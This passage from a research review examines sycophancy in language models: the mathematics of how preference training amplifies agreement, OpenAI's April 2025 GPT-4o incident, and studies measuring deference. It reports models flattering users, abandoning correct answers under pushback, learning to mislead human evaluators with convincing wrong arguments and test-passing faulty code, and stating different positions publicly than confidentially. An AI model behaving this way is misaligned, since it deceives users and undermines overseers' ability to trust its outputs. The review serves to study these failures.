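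The same thing happens with less tidy rewards. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let *t* = 1/β stand for the strength of optimization. The trained model's average agreement is the sum of π_base × *A* × e^(*tr*) over all answers, divided by the sum of π_base × e^(*tr*). If we differentiate this with respect to *t*, we get

change in average agreement = average of (*A* × *r*) − (average of *A*) × (average of *r*)

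The right-hand side is the covariance of agreement and reward among the model's current answers. It is positive when agreeable answers tend to score higher, and agreement then rises as optimization gets stronger. Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the covariance also equals

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where *p* is the model's current rate of agreement. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. If the base model had endorsed the false premise only 1% of the time, the training that produced 76% would have produced about 7%. A model that reliably corrects a mistake is therefore partly protected against raters who like to hear it confirmed.

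Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also show that the initial average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization. If every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeable answers score −1, and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3, then agreeable answers average −0.6 and the reward seems to discourage them. With a heavy penalty for drift (β = 4), agreement does fall, from 30% to 28%. With a lighter penalty (β = 1), it rises to 50%, because training makes the charming answers common.

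When rewards are learned from raters' comparisons, agreement can win most comparisons without earning a higher reward on average. Suppose raters compare ten agreeable answers with one correction. They prefer each of nine answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average reward is slightly lower than the correction's, because the fawning answer's large loss lowers the average more than the nine narrow wins raise it. Developers therefore can't tell whether their data will encourage sycophancy just by counting how often the agreeable answer won.

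### Measuring the reward gap, and correcting it

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, such as a wrong suggested answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

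On most prompts, then, the reward favored the truth. The researchers had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the model endorsed more mistakes on the minority of prompts where the reward favored agreement, and fewer on those where it favored correction. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

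This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change, but weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because the researchers instructed a model to endorse the mistake in exactly half the answers. Without that instruction, a model would endorse it in a different proportion of answers.

They also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false premise. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, this method finds the one closest to the ordinary trained model. In the worked example, the right penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement any further, so it would not correct sycophancy already present in the base model.

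Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Using the correction requires a program that can detect agreement reliably and a way to know which premises are false. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

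Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may like an answer because it is supportive, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the user's mistake, so the agreeable answer looks correct to her. The second problem should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because the prompt then reveals the rater's own opinion. The researchers therefore predict that data collected this way will produce more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

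### How much raters favor agreement

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). The researchers used 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, to predict which of two answers raters had preferred in a public Anthropic dataset. Their predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new examples, about as often as those of a much larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

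Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. This result is less damning than later summaries of the paper sometimes suggest, and is about what we would expect if agreement is only one of many things raters like. The reward model also sometimes scored a sycophantic answer higher than a truthful one.

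In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the question with three datasets, including Anthropic's. They objected that earlier work had often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree with a user who is right. They therefore had an AI grader judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. The grader matched the majority judgment of human labelers on about 92% of test items.

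| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters favoured agreement, but not by much, and often when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was about 14 points in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on answers. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer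 flattery.

A gap that looks small in a table of votes can have a large effect in preference training. If raters favored endorsing a false premise by 10.6 points, or about 55% to 45%, the formula would raise agreement from 30% to about 50% with β at 0.25. A gap of 1.5 points would raise it only to about 33%. These figures are rough because they ignore ties and use an invented β. The gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is almost as large as the one in the worked case.

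A reward model may also generalize badly from good data. If most users in a dataset are right, raters can reward agreement because it is accurate, and the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the preference data, so they can't say how often it happens.

### When the evaluator is another model

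Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for basing feedback on explicit rules or other AI models, which could avoid the biases of human raters. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that written rules can contain the same bias. They asked an AI model, Claude Opus, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that graders should avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

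The researchers then used such instructions to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a grader that emphasized the value and another with a grader that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group of copies agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, and the second group with 36.9%. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. We would expect this growth if optimization was gradually amplifying a bias in the reward.

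But the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen the values because they were likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rule can accidentally reward agreement, but not that most such rules do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

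OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

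A small change in the weights of two rewards can make training favour agreement over accuracy. In an invented example, suppose the main reward scores agreement with a false premise 0.5 lower than a correction, and user ratings score it 1 higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, agreement scores 0.35 lower overall, and training discourages it. At 40%, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and training encourages it. The direction changes once user ratings account for more than a third of the total. Developers could therefore add a modest amount of a useful signal and get a model that behaves quite differently.

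OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But when the company tried it on a small number of users, they seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. This trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

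OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and thought each might have contributed. The episode is the clearest public case of a company blaming user approval for sycophancy in a released model, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

### Sycophancy before preference training

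For years, studies disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before developers train them on people's preferences. If they are, approval cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. In another test that year, OpenAI's base models were hardly sycophantic at all. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviors.

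Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at various stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer. They then put an incorrect suggestion before the question, such as "I think the answer is B," and measured how much it shifted these probabilities.

A suggestion changes the model's answer only if it shifts the model toward the wrong answer by more than the correct answer's lead. The researchers measured both the shift and the lead in log-odds, the same units as the reward gap. If the correct answer leads the wrong one by 2, a suggestion worth 1 leaves the answer unchanged and a suggestion worth 3 overturns it. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore resist suggestion, or it may just have started with a large lead.

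Every base model moved toward the suggested answer. Base models moved further for a professor than for a stranger who was said to be nearly always wrong, and later training mostly preserved this order. But part of the effect had nothing to do with respect for anyone's opinion, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some deference to professors is also reasonable, so we shouldn't call the whole effect sycophancy.

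Training after the base stage made the models' leads about 2 to 20 times larger, while their accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The trained models changed their answers less often when they saw a suggestion, mainly because they started with larger leads. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the models had become less suggestible.

The results were different when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their correct answers. After further training, every version gave them up more often than its base model did, even among answers with similar leads. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. On the fifth of questions where they had been most certain, they still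 gave up between 6% and 52%, depending on the model.

When the user named a wrong answer instead, trained models adopted it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several models gave up their most certain answers almost as readily as their least certain ones, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception and usually kept its most certain answers.

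This tendency to give way to users was already present after instruction tuning, before preference training began. In Tülu 3, it was strongest at that stage, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, another open model, it increased at every stage. Preference training is therefore not the only source of this behavior and does not always contribute to it. These results fit the mathematics fairly well, because optimization can increase or decrease agreement depending on what the reward favors. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that models give way to users only because raters taught them to.

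We don't know what in the instruction-tuning examples produces the behavior. They may contain many exchanges in which a user points out a mistake and the assistant apologizes, and few in which the assistant politely keeps its answer. Yao and colleagues did not test this, and their main results cover only models of modest size that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the role of each training stage. Blank and colleagues found in 2026 that the tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training, and Genadi and colleagues found that some small base models give up their answers about half the time.

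### When the prompt reveals what the user thinks

A trained model can only agree with a user if it has some indication of what the user believes. Users sometimes state their opinions, but many assistants also receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier conversations. The model gets information about its audience this way, much as Tetlock's subjects learned whether their partner was liberal or conservative.

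Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models from five companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Each model answered the messages without any background, and again after reading various kinds of background. The table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement.

| Background before the message | Change (percentage points) |
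|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A one-paragraph profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message, not just to the presence of personal details. Nobody scored or retrained the models during the test, so they were adjusting to the audience as they answered.

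Personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different fictional user, so knowing the user's views can't be the whole explanation. Such conversations may make a model more sociable with anyone. Agreement also depended heavily on the message itself. Without any background, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it.

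Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that both conversation history and memory profiles made models more likely to agree with users. OpenAI had seen memory make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The fictional profiles were short, consistent and placed where they would have the most influence, while a real assistant's memory of a user may be patchy or out of date. The effect in ordinary use could be smaller than 7 points, or larger for someone who has told an assistant a lot about himself.

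## Whether models trained for approval reason better or only sound better

Experiments on accountability have compared people's public opinions with their confidential thoughts, and their judgments with the right answer. Researchers can make similar comparisons with a model by checking whether the reasoning it writes before an answer resembles the reasons it gives a reader afterwards, and whether its answers are correct or only convincing.

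### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers the researchers could check. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

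For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. Because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

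Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and the programmers had 10, and both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
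| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers hardly rose in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and evaluators' errors both rose by about 14 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work.

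Training made wrong answers more convincing in several ways. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or relied on invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more plausible. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

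When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that a wrong answer could earn by looking right, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

A model can learn to mislead without intending to, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this one, possibly because this model was mistaken and had no internal record of the truth to detect.

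The models had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading ones, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The programming reward also came from automatic tests, although it agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The experiment shows that approval can rise when accuracy doesn't, but not how often this happens in current models.

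### The cost of a warmer manner

People may approve of an answer partly because it is friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how friendliness affects accuracy. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

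The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to the worse cases.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. It shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

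Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

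Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. This explains the results for users with wrong beliefs quite well, but it is less clear why a warm model would do worse on a medical question when the user hasn't stated a belief.

This suggests that raters who reward only a pleasant manner could make a model less accurate. The evidence about preference training is indirect, because nobody rated the warm models' answers during training.

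### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

Many models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This could work like pre-emptive self-criticism if the steps expose a user's mistake, or like defensive bolstering if they only collect reasons for agreeing with the user.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models about 6,000 questions. Roughly half had a correct answer, and half were matters of opinion. Each model answered with and without written reasoning. The researchers then added a suggestion, either from the user ("I think the answer might be...") or from a Stanford professor. The suggestion always differed from the model's first answer, and on factual questions it was always wrong.

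The table shows how often the models adopted a user's wrong suggestion on factual questions.

| Model | First answer right, no reasoning | First answer right, reasoning | First answer wrong, no reasoning | First answer wrong, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 25.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 61.4% | 26.5% |
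| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 72.6% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 53.8% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as likely to adopt the suggestion. A professor's suggestion usually had more influence than a user's. Qwen changed 84% of its right answers to match the professor's suggestion without reasoning, and 21% with reasoning.

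Models adopted a user's suggestion more often when their first answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models give way more easily when they lack confidence. Giving way did less harm in these cases, because the model only exchanged one wrong answer for another.

The researchers conclude that reasoning protects right answers better than wrong ones, but their figures support this only weakly. When the suggestion came from a user, all five models that benefited from reasoning improved by more percentage points if their first answer had been wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, improved by 35 points on wrong first answers and 8 on right ones. When the suggestion came from the professor, three of the five improved more on right first answers and two on wrong ones.

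Sometimes a model reasoned at length and still gave the suggested answer. On factual questions, this reasoning often contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or invented facts. On matters of opinion, it tended to leave out opposing arguments. Its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone were much the same as without a suggestion, so a reader would have to check the argument to notice anything wrong.

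Feng and colleagues say that a model's reasoning can mask sycophancy. But when a model makes an arithmetic error and reaches the user's answer, the error might have led it there, or it might have made the error because it already favored that answer. In studies of people, it is similarly hard to tell whether thoughts change attitudes or attitudes change thoughts. In three open models, the researchers used internal activity to estimate which answer the model favored at ten points in its reasoning. The balance often shifted along the way, so the models probably weren't just writing steps to justify an answer they had already chosen.

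In the 1989 experiment, people shifted toward an audience's known views only after they had time to think, whereas most of these models shifted less when they reasoned. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since working through the steps can show that a sum is wrong but not that an opinion is. All six models were more sycophantic on matters of opinion, with or without reasoning.

### Reasons before and after a verdict

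In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave a reader afterwards. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. For each text, a judge model identified the main type of argument and asked the critical questions that type invites. For example, an argument from consequences invites the question of how likely those consequences are. The tested model answered, and two judge models scored its answers.

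Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of argument differed between the reasoning and the justification on 20–42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues think models recast their reasons in whatever form is easiest to defend briefly. If so, someone who reads only the justification will overestimate how much consequences mattered to the verdict.

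The small difference in quality may have a simpler explanation, which is that models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending their justification. A single judge model also labeled all the arguments, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent labeling, although this wouldn't easily explain why consequences became twice as common. The researchers had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, and they had to leave GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.

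This is closer to comparing a judge's notes with her published ruling than to running an accountability experiment with people, because nobody varied the audience. The ruling may differ from the notes because the public will read it, but also because she wrote it after deciding.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary rules about fairness and cheating and the other on inverted, self-serving versions of those rules. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that favoritism had decided a promotion, and sometimes added an instruction that encouraged fairness or selfishness. Two researchers classified the models' stated reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

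Without any special instruction, the original Llama model cited safety rules in 40% of the sampled cases and moral principles in another 40%. After the self-serving training, it cited self-interest in 85%. When instructed to be honest and fair, the retrained version cited moral principles in 100% of cases, while a selfish instruction led even the original model to cite self-interest in 85%. Each of these percentages comes from only about 20 responses. The self-serving training had less effect on Qwen, which still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time afterward.

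Nguyen and colleagues use the language of accountability and treat a model's stated reasons as its account of itself. But their study varied what the models had learned and were told to value, without changing who would read those reasons.

### Public and off-the-record answers

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), a third study, is closer to the human experiments. Two copies of a model discussed a decision for five rounds, for example as senior and junior researchers deciding whether to submit a paper. Before each public statement, the model also gave an answer that the prompt described as confidential and that the other copy never saw. In some conversations, the prompt made it risky for one participant to disagree, for example because it depended on the other for a grant.

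That participant's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time without such pressure and about 40% of the time when it had something to lose by disagreeing. Prompts that added a relationship but gave the participant more reason to keep its position had almost no effect, so the risk of loss seems to have mattered more than the added social detail. Under pressure, the rate varied widely among the ten models. It was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

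This looks more like lip service than what Tetlock and colleagues found in people, whose confidential notes also moved toward the partner's views. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that the confidential answer is not necessarily what the model "really thinks". It is an answer to a different prompt, and a promise of confidentiality may lead the model to write the kind of thing people say in confidence. The models were also playing characters with something to lose, and a realistic portrayal of a junior researcher might well include deferring in public.

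None of these three studies compared an audience whose views were known with one whose views were unknown, the comparison that mattered most in the human research. The decisions also had no correct answers. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether a model thinks more carefully when it has to satisfy a reader whose views it doesn't know.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Models also respond to how a user expresses an opinion. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this on 45 models in July and had extended the test to 106 by October. The models had to answer yes or no to questions about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options in each choice so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

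The table shows how often the models said yes, on average.

| Question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?", though we might expect a sycophantic model to agree most with a user who sounds sure. Part of the difference may come from a reasonable reading of "maybe", since Luna and Willow could both "maybe" be the better choice. That explanation works less well for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where the gap was still about 21 points.

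When the question ended in "right?", older models tended to agree slightly more and newer ones agreed less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Stating the same preference plainly ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models, so the drop with "right?" may not mean that newer models are more independent. In one OpenAI model, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points and the plain statement raised it by 48.

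The user's preference is just as clear in both cases, so newer models seem to be reacting to the wording. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained them against requests like this, but the experiment can't confirm it. The trend also depends on how the neutral question is worded. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, models of every generation agreed less when the user added "right?".

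Parikh also tested successive versions of four open models. The base models didn't reliably treat "maybe?" and "right?" differently, but all four models did by the end of training, with gaps of 10 to 28 points. These questions have no correct option, so agreement isn't a mistake. The results show that a model's answer changes easily with phrasing, so a test with only one phrasing can make a model look more independent than it is.

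### Sycophancy toward a person's self-image

Users who ask for advice often hope to hear that they behaved well, even if they state no opinion. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, built a test called ELEPHANT for such cases. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others.

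They compared eight models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Using indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

On average, the models did these things 47 percentage points more often than people. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the top comment had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 42% of the time on average, and between 18% and 65% depending on the model. In one example, GPT-4o excused a man who had left his trash hanging on a branch because the park had no bins.

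Cheng and colleagues found that datasets used for preference training reward these behaviors too. But internet commenters are often blunter than a good adviser would be. The test also doesn't show that a model changed its judgment to please anyone, since it might have given the same verdict to someone asking about another person's trash.

### What should count as sycophancy

A fair test of sycophancy has to distinguish yielding to evidence from yielding to someone's opinion, because accepting a good argument is not sycophantic. It also has to assess a model's tone separately from its judgment, because being kind is not sycophantic either.

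*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. Psychologists call language "conversationally receptive" when it shows a willingness to consider another person's view, such as by acknowledging it or finding points of agreement. A receptive critic can understand why someone likes a poem and still think it has serious flaws. She would be sycophantic if she praised the poem because that person liked it.

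Isley and colleagues found that common measures of social sycophancy, including three from ELEPHANT, don't reliably distinguish it from receptiveness. Among responses that blamed the person asking, those with higher sycophancy scores tended to be more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers then had a model rewrite people's blunt Reddit comments to sound more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

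In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with versions rewritten to be more receptive. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen. Those who agreed that the person was in the wrong liked the rewrites just as much. Model replies, which were already fairly receptive, gained only 0.13 points. Participants were predicting what would persuade someone, and nobody checked whether anyone took the advice.

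To measure deference separately, Isley and colleagues described each conflict twice, once in the user's own voice and once as a neutral story about a third person. A model gets 1 if it is easier on the user than on the third person, 0 if it is harsher, and 0.5 if its verdict is the same. The average is therefore

0.5 + (share of easier verdicts − share of harsher verdicts) / 2

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they didn't favor the user overall. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so its more lenient verdicts outnumbered its harsher ones by 12% of all cases.

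When the researchers told Claude to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores hardly changed when each model first wrote its judgment and then revised only the tone. Similarly, people in the 1989 study didn't shift toward their partner once they had marked their opinions, but they also thought in simpler ways afterwards. Isley and colleagues didn't test whether an early judgment has the same effect on models.

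Their test keeps the facts of the conflict the same, so it doesn't deal with users who offer new evidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) deal with this in *Pander Score* by removing prompts that contain new evidence. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and some from users who doubted it. Judge models estimated the probability of the claim implied by each prompt and each reply. The score measures how much the reply's confidence, in log-odds, shifts with the user's, multiplied by 100.

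Suppose one user seems 20% sure of a claim and another seems 80% sure. If a model with a score of 20 starts at 50% confidence, its replies would express about 43% confidence to the first user and 57% to the second. A test that counts only reversed answers could miss smaller shifts like this, such as a model calling an unlikely claim "uncertain".

Among the leading models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. All of them scored higher when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted. Those scores ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user.

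The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. That difference is large, since the leading models span 28 points. Parikh's results are another reason for caution, because Claude Fable 5, which hardly follows the user here, agreed 46 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?".

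Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Sycophancy means trying to win someone's favor, yet none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether a model's answers came across that way. Researchers instead gave models invented user profiles, asked "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or pictures, or had another model judge the answers. A model might fail such a test because it is easily confused, or because it is sensibly adapting to the user. Batzner and colleagues recommend a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure how people perceive the answers.

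Later work partly answers this complaint. Isley and colleagues asked people to compare the replies, and Botas and colleagues checked their judge models against human readers (correlations of 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for prompts). But neither study asked people whether a reply seemed sycophantic, and people's impressions can't settle the matter alone. People can judge whether a reply feels fawning, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved more wrong answers after the model was trained because nothing about those answers seemed wrong to them.

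## Rewarding reasoning steps or final answers in models

Evaluators who judge an answer by how convincing it looks can approve a wrong one. Outcome supervision avoids this if the problem has a known solution. Developers use process supervision hoping that the model will also learn to reach right answers for good reasons.

### One solution, two rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use simple versions of both rewards:

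outcome reward = 1 if the final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't

process reward = correct steps / total steps

Here is an invented example. Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each, and a model has to work out what she spends. It writes:

1. 4 × 3 = 14
2. 2 × 5 = 8
3. 14 + 8 = 22

The answer, $22, is right because one mistake adds 2 and the other subtracts 2. The outcome reward is 1, but the process reward is 1/3.

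Suppose the model's next attempt gets 12 for the pens and 10 for the notebooks, then adds them up to 23. The outcome reward is now 0 and the process reward is 2/3. Training on outcomes would make the lucky solution more likely, and training on steps would favor the one with the slip at the end. Developers can also mix the rewards:

λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

The lucky solution then scores 1 − 2λ/3, and the one with the slip scores 2λ/3. The solution with the slip scores higher only if the process reward has more than three quarters of the total weight.

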